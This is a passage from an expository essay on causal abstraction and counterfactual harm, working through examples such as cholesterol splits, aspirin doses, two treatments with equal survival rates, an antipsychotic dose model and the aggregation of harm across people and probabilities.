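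if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ(f(v, u)) = τ(f(v′, u))

for every context u and every coarse variable. Total cholesterol fails because the states (140, 60) and (155, 45) have the same total, but one leads to D = 0 and the other to D = 1. As with the pipes when pipe B carried a stronger pollutant, no equation can give D in terms of the total.

This condition is much stricter than a single claim of harm requires. It must hold in every context and for every merged value, with no exception for fine states too rare to matter in practice. A claim about one patient requires agreement only among the realisers of one contrast in one context.

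A coarse variable can also have a determinate effect on one outcome but not on another. Spirtes and Scheines vary their example so that the risk of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 when total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whichever form of cholesterol makes it up. Setting the total to medium now has a determinate effect on heart disease. But HDL also causes a different disease, whose chance is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. The effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how someone reaches that total.

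Calories raise the same issue. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe a food scientist who proposes to replace the carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with a single calorie count, at four calories per gram of carbohydrate or protein and nine per gram of fat. Ninety grams of carbohydrate and 40 grams of fat each come to 360 calories. Both may have the same effect on a diner's weight, but their effects on a diabetic's blood sugar will differ. So if the diner is diabetic, "the extra 360 calories harmed him" might be clear as a claim about his weight but not about his diabetes.

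Spirtes and Scheines give a reason not to expect the different realisers of a coarse cause to have the same effect by coincidence. Methods that infer causes from data usually assume that statistical independence between variables comes from the causal structure, not from exact numerical coincidences. In their diagram, LDL and HDL each affect the heart separately. If only the sum matters, the two effects must match exactly, which the usual assumption rules out. Spirtes and Scheines had to weaken the assumption to allow for cases where only the total matters. Once they also allow for ambiguous interventions, their methods return "can't tell" more often.

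### Aspirin

In other cases, merging loses nothing. In *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, Ibeling and Icard (2023) consider people who take 300, 400, 500 or 600 milligrams of aspirin, and a coarse model that records only whether they took any. They use the Rubin causal model, which lists the outcome each treatment would produce for each person. The coarse model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one as long as every dose produces the same outcome in the same person. Equal average outcomes across the doses would not be enough, because the averages can match even when one dose harms a person whom another spares.

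Statisticians have long assumed this as part of the "stable unit treatment value assumption," which includes the requirement that no treatment come in different versions with different outcomes. Ibeling and Icard observe that this requirement is what makes it safe to merge the doses.

Suppose a man takes 500 milligrams of aspirin and his stomach bleeds, as it would have at any of the four doses. Then "500 milligrams rather than none harmed him" and "aspirin rather than none harmed him" are both true. The coarse model also leaves out no harm from taking one dose rather than another, because another dose would not have helped him.

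Now suppose that only the 500 and 600 milligram doses cause bleeding. (These variations on the example come from no published source.) Taking aspirin rather than none still harmed the man. We know that he took 500 milligrams, and there is only one way to take none. But the coarse model doesn't show that taking 500 milligrams rather than 300 harmed him.

The claim is less clear when the merged value is the contrast. Suppose a woman with a severe headache takes nothing, and only 600 milligrams of aspirin would have relieved it. It is unclear whether going without aspirin harmed her, because the contrast, "taking aspirin", has four realisers, and three of them would have left her in pain. Someone who merges treatments should be more careful about claims that a person suffered for lack of the treatment than about claims that the treatment hurt her.

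### Refusing the question or narrowing it

When a contrast is ambiguous, a modeller can decline to give a verdict. Ibeling and Icard's framework makes this easy to express, because a Rubin causal model need not define an outcome for every intervention. In one of their examples, a treatment has the values 0, 1 and 2, and the coarse model merges 1 and 2. If setting the treatment to 1 gives one outcome and setting it to 2 gives another, no coarse abstraction can define the outcome of the merged treatment. A modeller can leave that outcome undefined and still use the variable for other purposes, such as recording a patient's total cholesterol.

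The patient with heart disease loses little if we refuse to say whether the rise in her total cholesterol harmed her, because she took a particular drug and the claim that the drug harmed her has a definite answer. She loses more if her old records contain only totals. If nobody knows what caused the rise either, "can't tell" may be the only answer she gets.

Another response is to allow only some interventions, as Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of an exact transformation permits. Suppose we allow only interventions that leave HDL at 50 or above. Every split of 200 then has an LDL of at most 150, so she is well on all of them, and the rise to 220 harmed her. More generally, if HDL cannot go below h, LDL exceeds HDL by at most T − 2h at a total of T, so she is certain to be well at any total up to 100 + 2h. The claim of harm is therefore definite for contrasts up to 180 with a floor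 of 40, and up to 200 with a floor of 50.

Other restrictions give the opposite verdict. If the modeller allows only interventions that leave LDL at 165, a total of 200 requires an HDL of 35. The difference between LDL and HDL is then 130, the patient is ill either way, and the rise did not harm her. The modeller therefore needs to justify a restriction, for example with evidence that no available treatment lowers HDL below 50. Such evidence is no different in principle from evidence that Veronica could have pulled Betty out without breaking her arm.

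### Drawing a realiser at random

Xia and Bareinboim want coarse models to remain usable even when the invariance condition fails. They point out that machine learning researchers routinely compress data without checking the condition, and usually can't check it because they don't have the true fine model. Their solution, a *projected abstraction*, splits each fine variable into a part that the coarse model keeps and a part that it loses. The lost part becomes a background variable with a probability distribution. Setting total cholesterol to 200 then means randomly drawing how that total is divided. They prove that the model their algorithm builds gives the same probabilities as the fine model for every coarse question, including counterfactual ones, provided each coarse intervention is understood as a draw of this kind.

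A projected abstraction gives the patient's claim a number. Suppose that 70% of the draws for a total of 200 have an LDL of 150 or less. She is actually ill, with utility 0. If the default is a total of 200, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives

0.7 × (1 − 0) + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Xia and Bareinboim do not calculate harm themselves, and this application of their method is not from a published source.

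The 0.7 is the probability that she would have been well if someone had set her total to 200 by drawing a split from that distribution. It differs in meaning from the expected harm of 0.3 that the operator of pipe A calculated earlier, because he didn't know whether pipe B would discharge and would find out by the end of the day. Here we already know the patient's LDL, her HDL and the equation for the disease. The uncertainty is about what "a total of 200" means, so more tests on her would not change the 0.7, and only a different distribution would.

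So the choice of distribution matters a great deal. Always using the same realiser, or always reporting the lowest or highest possible probability, seems to Xia and Bareinboim arbitrary and unlikely to be what anyone means. They also reject equal weights, because some realisers are much more common than others. They propose weighting each realiser by its frequency among cases with the same coarse value and the same values of the variables that directly influence it. When there are hidden common causes, the weights must also take account of them.

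They illustrate this with two insurance companies that both sell the same two cheap plans. One plan pays 90% of claims and the other pays 10%. The more reputable company sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, and its rival does the reverse. If the companies sell equally many policies, the average approval rate under a cheap plan is 0.5 when we ignore which company sold it. The rate is 0.74 for the reputable company's customers and 0.26 for its rival's.

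Under the same rule, the patient's harm depends on which other variables the model contains. Suppose half the people with a total cholesterol of 200 eat one diet, half eat another, and the share with an LDL of 150 or less is 90% on the first diet and 50% on the second. Her harm is 0.7 if the model leaves out diet, but 0.9 or 0.5, depending on what she eats, if the model includes it. The rule determines the weights only after the modeller has chosen the variables and the population. A drug company facing a claim would prefer a population in which a total of 200 usually goes with heart disease, and the patient would prefer one in which it rarely does.

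A more basic problem is that the draw also applies to the total she already has. Suppose that 60% of people with a total of 220 have an LDL of 160 or less, which would have kept her well. In the projected model, setting her total to 220, where it already is, gives her a 0.6 probability of being well. The harm of a total of 220 is then 0.6 compared with 220 itself, and 0.7 compared with 200. Of that 0.7, 0.6 comes from replacing her actual split with a typical one, and 0.1 from changing the total. A reader who sees the 0.7 without the 0.6 will probably greatly overestimate how much harm the total caused.

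Ibeling and Icard identify the rule that fails here as *composition*, which implies that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. Every structural causal model obeys this rule, but merging values can produce a coarse model that violates it. Ibeling and Icard also prove that any Rubin causal model, including one that breaks the rule, is a constructive abstraction of some more detailed model that a structural causal model can represent. A violation can therefore always be explained by lost detail. Halpern's 2015 definition relies on composition when it holds a witness at its actual values, so it cannot simply be applied to a projected model.

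Xia and Bareinboim considered an option that avoids this, in which the modeller uses the realiser the person would have had anyway whenever it fits the coarse value. The patient would then keep her 165 and 55 when someone sets her total to 220, and the harm of 220 compared with itself would be 0. But this option doesn't determine her split at a total of 200, since her actual values don't add up to 200. It also makes the outcome depend on the unobserved factors behind each person's split, which makes effects harder to estimate from data. These are good reasons to reject the option when estimating an effect in a population, but weaker ones when judging harm to a patient whose readings are on file.

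Projection can also create a harm that the fine model does not contain. A customer of the less reputable company has the bad cheap plan, and the company refuses his claim. The reputable company would have sold him the expensive plan, which would not have covered the claim either, though its good cheap plan would have. In the fine model, his choice of company did not harm him, because changing the company leaves him without payment whether or not we hold his plan fixed. In the projected model, we can hold fixed only that his plan is cheap. Switching companies then gives him a 0.8 probability of getting the good cheap plan, which would pay his claim. Xia and Bareinboim note that projection adds an arrow from the company to the claim. This arrow makes the new verdict possible.

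The table collects the verdicts on the patient's total of 220 under the different treatments of the contrast.

| Contrast | Splits considered | Without the rise she would have been | Did the rise harm her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | all | well | yes |
| 200 | all | well or ill, depending on the split | no definite answer |
| 200 | HDL at least 50 | well | yes |
| 200 | LDL kept at 165 | ill | no |
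| 200 | random draw | well with probability 0.7 | expected harm 0.7 |

Xia and Bareinboim test their method on images of coloured handwritten digits, in which zeros are usually red and fives are usually cyan. The hardest question they ask is what an image of a five would have looked like if the digit had been a zero. The right answer is a cyan zero. An earlier method could answer this with a 16-dimensional summary of each image but failed when the summary was a single bit. Their projected method still produced good images from a single bit, because it fills in the missing detail by sampling. Any realistic detail will do for an image, but in a judgment of harm the sampled detail may decide the verdict, as the patient's split of cholesterol does.

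### Finding a better coarse variable

The remaining option is to replace total cholesterol with a coarse variable that meets the condition. In the toy model, LDL minus HDL meets it. "The rise in the difference from 80 to 110 harmed her" is true whatever levels of LDL and HDL give the difference of 80.

We found this variable easily because we wrote the equation ourselves. Someone who has only data would find it much harder. In their 2024 paper, Xia and Bareinboim prove that, without further knowledge of the fine model, the only grouping of values guaranteed to meet the condition is the one that puts each value in its own group, which doesn't coarsen anything.

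*Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* (Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with three images, two of which show the same animal, once upright and once on its side. A modeller can safely merge those two if the outcome is whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but not if the outcome is whether it is lying on its side, and the images alone don't show which outcome matters.

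Their method starts from known *structural invariances*, which are changes to the fine values that never alter anything those values directly affect, in any context. If rotating an image is such a change, then an image and its rotated copy can share a coarse value. The method groups two fine values together whenever a chain of known invariances connects them, so values in the same group never differ in their effects. For images, where nobody could list the groups by hand, Kroeger and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to give similar summaries to altered copies of the same image and different summaries to different images. They support the approach with experiments, including some on images, and describe it as the first to learn smaller summaries that meet the strict form of the condition without weakening the conclusions a researcher can draw.

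The groups are only as coarse as the known invariances make them. In one example, three districts each vote for candidate A or B, and the majority wins. Since the order of the votes doesn't matter, the eight possible results fall into four groups, according to how many districts voted for A. Two groups would be enough to determine the winner, but we can't tell this from the invariance about order alone.

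The method also depends on the invariances being true. In the cholesterol model, if a researcher knows that adding the same amount to both LDL and HDL changes nothing, the method would group the states by the difference between LDL and HDL. (This application is not in their paper.) If she wrongly believes that replacing a milligram of HDL with a milligram of LDL changes nothing, the method would group them by the sum of LDL and HDL. It would not warn her of the mistake, because it takes the invariances as given.

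## Two treatments with the same survival rate: right averages, wrong harm

Total cholesterol fails as a coarse variable because setting it has no single effect. But a model can predict the effect of every treatment correctly and still give the wrong answer about harm. Richens and colleagues open their paper with the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but they say doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it.

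Their causal model of the patients has three independent background variables. Half the patients are robust (they recover without treatment), 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 dies only if she is resistant and not robust, so her probability of death is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. A patient on treatment 2 dies only if she is allergic, so her probability of death is also 0.2.

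Let survival have utility 1 and death utility 0, and let the default action be no treatment. The expected harm of a treatment is then the probability that a patient dies on it but would have survived without it. For treatment 1 this is 0, because only robust patients survive untreated, and they all survive treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is the probability of being both robust and allergic, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 2 saves 40% of all patients and kills 10%, while treatment 1 saves 30% and kills none, so both raise survival by 30 percentage points.

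This contrast depends on taking no treatment as the default. If we instead compare all three options at once, as Beckers and colleagues do, with survival as the default outcome, treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die on it but would have survived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 also harms 16%, the allergic patients who die on it but would have survived untreated or on treatment 1, so neither treatment is more harmful.

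### What a trial leaves open

A large randomised trial of the two treatments would find survival rates of 50% without treatment and 80% with either one. For either treatment, let h be the share of patients it harms, meaning those who survive only if untreated. Since 50% survive untreated, 50% − h survive either way. Since 80% survive with treatment, 30% + h survive only with it. The remaining 20% − h die either way. No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 20%, and every value in that range gives the same trial results.

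| Patients who survive | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Most harm the rates allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| with or without treatment | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| only without treatment (the harm) | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| in neither case | 20% | 10% | 0% |

If a share p survives untreated and a share q survives with treatment, the harm is at least max{0, p − q} and at most min{p, 1 − q}.

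The gap matters even more for a claim about one person. Suppose a patient dies on treatment 2 and her family asks whether it harmed her. In the model of Richens and colleagues, half the patients who die on treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so the probability that it harmed her is 0.5. The trial results alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

To estimate harm, an analyst might assume that a patient's outcome with treatment is independent of her outcome without it. Richens and colleagues point out that anyone who calculates harm from the risks in a clinical trial has to make this assumption. It gives a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for both treatments, which is right for treatment 2 but wrong for treatment 1, which causes no harm.

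*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) separates two kinds of assumption that an ordinary causal model combines. Interventional assumptions concern what happens to a population if everyone receives a given treatment, and experiments can usually test them. Counterfactual assumptions concern how one patient's outcomes under different treatments are related. Most of these cannot be tested, because nobody can observe the same patient on the same occasion both with and without the treatment.

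De Lara imagines a trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10. At dose t, health is normally distributed with a mean of 10 sin(πt/14) and a standard deviation of 1. In one model, each patient's health is this mean plus a personal deviation that is the same at every dose. In another, the deviation changes sign when the dose passes 5, so a patient who does better than average at dose 4 does worse than average at dose 6. Both models predict the same distribution of health at each dose.

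The models imply different amounts of harm. The following figures are calculated from De Lara's equations and do not appear in his paper. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves average health by about 1.9. In the first model, every patient gains that amount, so the higher dose harms nobody. In the second, the higher dose leaves about 17% of patients worse off. In De Lara's third model, where a patient's outcomes at nearby doses are similar but not perfectly linked, the figure is about 1.5%.

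De Lara proposes specifying the two kinds of assumption separately, so that an analyst can change the counterfactual part without changing what the trials have established. The analyst then chooses the counterfactual part instead of estimating it. The statistician Philip Dawid called such counterfactuals "metaphysical" and wanted causal analysis to do without them. De Lara replies that definitions of harm and of fairness to individuals rely on them. Neither approach adds evidence about the patient who died, but De Lara's gives the family an answer that rests openly on an assumption, while Dawid's would give them none.

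### Splitting the patients into groups

More detail about the patients can replace the assumption. (The calculations here and the proof after them come from no published source.) Suppose doctors can test for the allergy before treatment, and a trial reports survival separately for each group. Half of the allergic patients survive untreated and none survive treatment 2, so the treatment harms half of them. Everyone else survives treatment 2, so it harms none of them. Since 20% of patients are allergic, the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%, and no other value fits the results.

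Suppose doctors also record severity, calling the disease mild in robust patients and severe in the rest. Allergic patients with mild disease would all survive untreated but all die on treatment 2, while those with severe disease die either way. The 10% now consists of certain harm to a tenth of the patients and no harm to anyone else.

| Patients | Share | Survive untreated | Survive treatment 2 | Harm within the group |
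|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 100% | 50% | 80% | between 0% and 20% |
| not allergic | 80% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| allergic | 20% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| allergic, mild disease | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| allergic, severe disease | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If doctors test for resistance to treatment 1 instead, the possible harm still ranges from 0 to 20% of the whole population. Resistant patients have a 50% survival rate with or without that treatment, which is compatible with the treatment harming none of them or half of them. Testing for severity would remove this uncertainty, since treatment 1 never kills a patient with mild disease.

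Someone who has only group averages might take the harm to be the fall in average utility within each group, or 0 if the average rises. This figure is never too high. For each patient, let D be her utility without treatment minus her utility with it. Her harm is max{0, D}, which is never below D and never below 0. The average harm in a group is therefore never below the average of D and never below 0, so

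average of max{0, D} ≥ max{0, average of D}.

The right-hand side is the harm computed from the group's averages. Adding up the groups gives the same inequality for the whole population, so harm computed from averages can understate the actual harm but never overstate it. The two sides are equal only when no group contains both patients the treatment hurts and patients it helps.

The same argument, with subgroups in place of patients, shows that splitting a group into smaller ones can raise the computed harm but not lower it. For treatment 2, the computed harm is 0 for the population as a whole, 10% once the allergy is known, and still 10% when severity is added. The greatest harm consistent with the rates falls from 20% to 10%.

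The proof assumes that the averages are accurate and that the treatment does not affect which group a patient belongs to. It also applies only to total harm, not to each patient's harm. For example, an allergic patient with severe disease has an expected harm of 0.5 as a member of the allergic group, although treatment 2 does not harm her.

### Agreement in every context

An exact transformation requires only that a coarse and a fine model assign the same probabilities after matching interventions. Suppose we change the model of treatment 2 so that every allergic patient is robust. Survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with it, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, with every variable and intervention matched to itself. But the harm is 10% in the original model and 20% in the changed one.

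Beckers and Halpern objected that a well-chosen probability distribution can hide such differences, though they did not have harm in mind. Their first remedy was the *uniform* transformation. It requires that for every probability distribution over the fine contexts, some distribution over the coarse contexts makes the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one.

To see the effect of this requirement, suppose a coarse model leaves out the harmed patients and contains only people who survive either way, people who survive only with treatment, and people who die either way. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, it matches the survival rates for treatment 2, so it is an exact transformation. But if the fine model puts all its probability on one robust, allergic patient, she is certain to survive untreated and certain to die on treatment 2. No mixture of the three coarse types can reproduce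 both outcomes, so the transformation is not uniform.

Beckers and Halpern prove that a transformation is uniform exactly when some function matches each fine context to a coarse one in which every allowed intervention has the corresponding result. This result implies a condition under which harm carries over, though their paper does not derive it. If the treatment and the default action are both allowed interventions, and utility depends only on what the coarse model records, then the patient's utility under either action is the same in each fine context as in its matched coarse context, and so is her loss. If each coarse context also has the total probability of the fine contexts matched to it, the expected harm is the same in both models.

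The condition on probabilities is necessary. A coarse model that contains all four types of patient satisfies the uniform definition, but if their shares are wrong, it can match every survival rate and still give the wrong harm. Even the stricter kinds of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern later defined do not constrain these shares, because their definitions compare only equations.

The matched interventions also have to represent the same action. Beckers and Halpern describe two models with variables X₁ and X₂. In the first, X₂ copies X₁, and in the second the two are independent. If the only allowed interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to the same value in the second, each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Suppose X₁ represents taking a drug and X₂ represents recovering. Withholding the drug prevents recovery in the first model, but the drug has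 no effect in the second. Yet withholding it in the first model corresponds to both withholding it and directly blocking recovery in the second. This cannot happen in an abstraction, because the modeller cannot choose which interventions match.

### Algorithms that learn only from outcomes

Trial results cannot distinguish the two treatments, and neither can an algorithm that learns only from outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove a theorem based on this. They call an objective *factual* if it depends only on the action, the circumstances and the actual outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Expected utility and the usual reward functions in machine learning are factual. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm.

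The theorem covers a default action and two others, and assumes that for any two of the three, the best outcome of one is better for the person than the worst outcome of the other. Then, for every factual objective, there is some change in how actions produce outcomes after which maximising that objective permits strictly harmful choices, even if the algorithm is retrained after the change.

In a hypothetical second world, the treatments exchange roles, so that treatment 1 kills 10% of patients who would have lived and treatment 2 kills none. Both treatments have the same survival rate in both worlds, so an algorithm that maximises survival is indifferent between them and may choose the harmful one. A designer could add a penalty for deaths on treatment 2, which works in the first world but favours the harmful treatment in the second. Any other factual objective also ranks the treatments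 the same way in both worlds, so it must go wrong in at least one. The general proof constructs such pairs of worlds by shifting a little probability between combinations of outcomes, as changing h does in the trial.

The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. Richens and colleagues propose a different objective, which subtracts the expected harm, multiplied by a constant λ, from utility. They prove that for any positive λ, this objective never permits a strictly harmful choice in any environment. But to calculate the harm, the algorithm needs a causal model that is right about how each patient's possible outcomes are related. The outcomes it collects are the same in both worlds, so they can't show which model to use. Richens and colleagues assume the model is known, and describe how to find upper bounds on the harm when it isn't. The upper bound is 20%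 for both treatments, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

Sometimes the missing outcome is easy to work out. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which also multiplies her possible losses. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, although it can only help her, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. One that penalises harm multiplies by 20 when λ is below about 12, and otherwise makes the trade. Anyone can calculate afterwards what the original investment would have earned, because the market moves the same way whatever the assistant does. There is no similar way to find out what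 would have happened to a dead patient without treatment.

### The dose of an antipsychotic

Richens and colleagues also apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They take a model from a published meta-analysis of randomised trials, which predicts the reduction in a patient's symptoms on a standard psychiatric scale:

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε.

Here a is the daily dose in milligrams and f is a smooth curve that makes the benefit level off and then decline. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ vary randomly, and ε is the remaining noise. Utility equals the reduction in symptoms, and the default is a dose of zero.

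The average effect is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a small gain in effect brings a large increase in harm. According to the paper's calculations, a dose somewhat below 19.3 mg reduces expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%.

These percentages describe a very small quantity. Under the paper's formula and parameters, the average improvement at 19.3 mg is about 10.4 points, and the expected harm is about 0.005 points. (The harm figure and the recalculations that follow are not in the paper.) Removing 90% of that harm spares the average patient less than a hundredth of a point, which is why λ has to be so large before it changes the dose much. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm.

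The harm is so small partly because of a counterfactual assumption. The model gives each patient the same ε at every dose, so ε cancels in the comparison between her outcomes with and without the drug. Suppose instead that ε has a standard deviation of 10 points and takes an independent value at each dose. The distribution of outcomes at any single dose stays the same, so a trial that gives each patient one dose could not distinguish the two assumptions. But the expected harm at 19.3 mg rises about 400 times, to about 2.07 points, and lowering the dose to 17.3 mg reduces it only to 2.05. Under the original assumption, the same change of dose removes about three quarters of the harm. De Lara warns that models with additive noise are popular and look general, but settle every counterfactual question in advance.

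The same difficulty affects their example of how a cautious factual objective can fail. The objective penalises variance, and they add a noise term, η(10 − 0.5a), to the model so that untreated patients vary widely and higher doses reduce this variation. They say the objective then selects a dose that is both less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg. With a large enough penalty, it selects about 17 mg. If all of a patient's variation comes from a single random number that the dose scales up or down, expected harm is higher at 17 mg, as they say, at 0.14 points against 0.10. But if η is independent of the other noise, as their equation suggests, expected harm is *lower* at 17 mg, at 0.59 against 0.87. The two assumptions give each dose the same distribution of outcomes but reverse which dose is more harmful.

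### Inferring an agent's beliefs about harm

An observer faces the same limits when trying to infer what harm an AI system expects from its own actions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, suppose that the system acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and chose the action with the highest expected utility. They also assume that the system is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the results of each decision in its training environment. The observer knows these results but not the system's model.

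Many internal models fit the same results, so the observer can at best find a range for the system's beliefs. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the person would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range for this kind of fairness always has a width of 1, on a scale where utility runs from 0 to 1, and always includes perfect fairness. The observer can therefore never tell from behaviour that the system regards its decisions as unfair. For harm, they argue that behaviour does narrow the range.

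However, their printed bounds on harm do not match their definition. They define the harm of a decision as the expected value of max{0, Y₀ − Y₁}, where Y₀ is the utility under a baseline decision and Y₁ the utility under the decision in question, each either 0 or 1. If the average utility is 0.5 under the baseline and 0.8 under the decision in question, as with the two treatments, their formula puts the harm between 0.3 and 0.5, but by their definition it must lie between 0 and 0.2. The printed formula actually bounds the probability that *both* decisions turn out well. If both always do, it gives a harm of 1, when the true harm is 0.

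If p and q are the average utilities under the baseline and the decision, the formula for a trial gives the correct range for harm, from max{0, p − q} to min{p, 1 − q}. This range supports the paper's qualitative claim. A system's model may predict that treatment 2 kills nobody who would otherwise have lived, or that it kills as many as 20% of patients in this way. If the system optimizes only for survival, it will make the same choices in both cases.

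## Two children and a thousand small shocks: dividing the outcome more finely

A survival rate records how many patients lived but not which ones. The outcome in a model of a single decision can be just as coarse. Beckers and colleagues give an example that resembles *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a camp doctor forces a mother to decide which of her two children will live. Let X be 1 if she saves the first child and 2 if she saves the second. She chooses 1, so the first child lives and the second dies. She would be best off with both children alive, equally badly off with either one alone, and worst off with neither. Let these utilities be 1, 0.5 and 0, and let the default be 1. (The figures are invented.)

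Suppose the only other variable is N, the number of children who survive. N is 1 whatever she does, and there is nothing else to hold fixed, so her choice harms nobody under any of the definitions.

We now add L₁ and L₂, which record whether each child lives. L₁ is 1 when X = 1, L₂ is 1 when X = 2, and the outcome is the pair (L₁, L₂). If we hold L₁ at its actual value of 1 and switch X to 2, both children live. Her choice therefore causes her to lose one child rather than none, which satisfies H2. H1 holds because her utility of 0.5 is below the default. H3 holds because, with nothing held fixed, switching would have left her just as badly off. So her choice strictly harmed her, by 0.5. On the comparative account, she suffers no harm, because the two choices give her equal utility.

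### Who was harmed

The verdict of strict harm depends on having a variable for the first child's survival that a witness can hold fixed, just as the verdict in Batman's case depended on K. Dividing the outcome is not enough by itself. Suppose the outcome has four values, one for each combination of living and dead children, but the model has no separate variables for the two children. Switching X then replaces one outcome worth 0.5 with another worth 0.5, so there is no harm. If we instead restore the coarse outcome and add the two variables, so that N = L₁ + L₂, then holding L₁ at 1 and switching X gives N = 2, and the strict harm returns.

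Beckers and colleagues seem to rule out such a witness elsewhere in the same paper. They combine everything that makes up the outcome into one variable, O, to prevent interventions on its parts. Each child's survival is part of the outcome, so a modeller who follows this rule cannot hold L₁ fixed, and the harm disappears. She could reply that the children's survival causes the outcome and is not part of it, but the same reply would exempt any part of any outcome from the rule.

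The definition applies to one person's utility at a time, and in this example the person is the mother. The verdicts for each member of the family are as follows, with "save the second child" as the default action. Each child's utility is 1 if that child lives and 0 otherwise. (The verdicts on the children come from no published source.)

| Whose utility | Comparative account | H1 and H2 | H3 as well | Harm against the default action |
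|---|---|---|---|---|
| the mother | no harm | harm | strict harm | 0 |
| the first child | no harm | no harm | no harm | 0 |
| the second child | harm | harm | strict harm | 1 |

The second child's death depends on the choice in the ordinary but-for sense, so no witness is needed to find harm to her. A model that contains only N cannot express this verdict, because N = 1 is consistent with both her survival and her death, so the outcome must be divided.

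The verdict on the mother is doubtful. The witness holds fixed the survival of the child she saved while she saves the other instead, so both live. By this reasoning, any choice between two goods counts as harmful if the default includes both. If a woman takes one of two jobs, and we hold that salary fixed while she takes the other job, she has two salaries. A default of one salary prevents a finding of harm, but a mother's natural default is that both her children live.

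The equations are also the same as those for the heart attack when a cannonball is on its way. Saving the first child takes the place of the heart attack, and that child's death takes the place of the cannonball death that never happened. The two cases would differ only if somebody intervened to kill both children. So H2 has to count both as harm, just as it had to treat Batman's heart attack and the officer's failure to attempt a rescue alike. Most people would probably say that the camp doctor harmed the mother and that her choice did not. All the definitions agree about the doctor, as long as the model has a variable for whether he forces the choice and both children live if he does not.

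### Adding up harm over people and chances

A policymaker who affects thousands of people needs some way to combine their harms. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues start from the amount of harm that an event does to one person in one context. If the context is uncertain, they multiply the harm in each context by a weight and add the results:

harm to a person = Σ w(Pr(u)) · harm in context u.

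Here Pr(u) is the probability of context u, and w is a function that can adjust probabilities to reflect people's attitudes to them. If w leaves every probability unchanged, the formula gives ordinary expected harm. Summing the results over everyone gives a total for society.

They reject the plain total because it counts a unit of harm to one person as equivalent to a unit of harm to another, and because it ignores how the harm is distributed. Suppose that under either of two policies, 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 each suffer 1 unit of harm. They expect us to feel very differently about a policy whose victims all come from a poor minority than about one that picks its victims at random. Similarly, a policy certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of that harm, but psychological research suggests that people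 find singling out a victim especially troubling.

They account for distribution by adding a penalty α if a listed group's average harm exceeds the population's by more than β. Suppose, using invented figures, that all 1,000 victims live in one district of 2,000 people. The average harm is 0.5 in the district and 0.01 in the whole population. With β = 0.1 and α = 500, the policy scores 1,500, while one that spreads the same harm evenly scores 1,000. But if the model lists only four quarters of the city, with 25,000 people each, the worst quarter's average is 0.04, too low for a penalty, and both policies score 1,000.

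The list can also be too fine. Beckers and colleagues suggest that it might include every set of up to five people. Before a random draw of 1,000 victims, each person has an expected harm of 0.01, so no set stands out. After the draw, each victim is a set of one with a harm of 1, and the penalty applies. The total therefore changes once the victims are identified, although the policy is the same.

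The weights also depend on how finely the model divides the contexts. Beckers and colleagues use the weights to explain why people drive at the speed limit. In their example, driving at 80% of the limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of dying on a trip, and a crash has a utility of −1,000,000. Without the weights, expected harm is about 0.5 for the faster speed and 0.1 for the slower one, which makes people's preference for the faster speed look mistaken. If w treats a probability of one in two million as 0, the faster speed has no expected harm and becomes the better choice.

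Suppose a worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in an accident this year, and w sets any probability below one in a million to 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. (This example comes from no published source.) If one context covers all the fatal accidents, and death is a harm of 1, her expected harm is 0.001. If the model has a separate context for a fatal accident in each of the year's 8,760 hours, each context has a probability of about one in 8.8 million, and her expected harm is 0. A function that overweights small probabilities would make her expected harm grow with each division. The modeller can avoid both results by adding up the probabilities of all contexts in which the worker suffers the same harm and then weighting the sum.

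Beckers and colleagues also apply the weights to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One premature death seems worse than any number of moderate headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for pills. Yet that risk, which on average kills five people, seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues resolve this circularity by pointing out that the risk comes from driving in the second comparison and from poisonous gas in the third, and that people ignore the familiar risk but exaggerate the frightening one.

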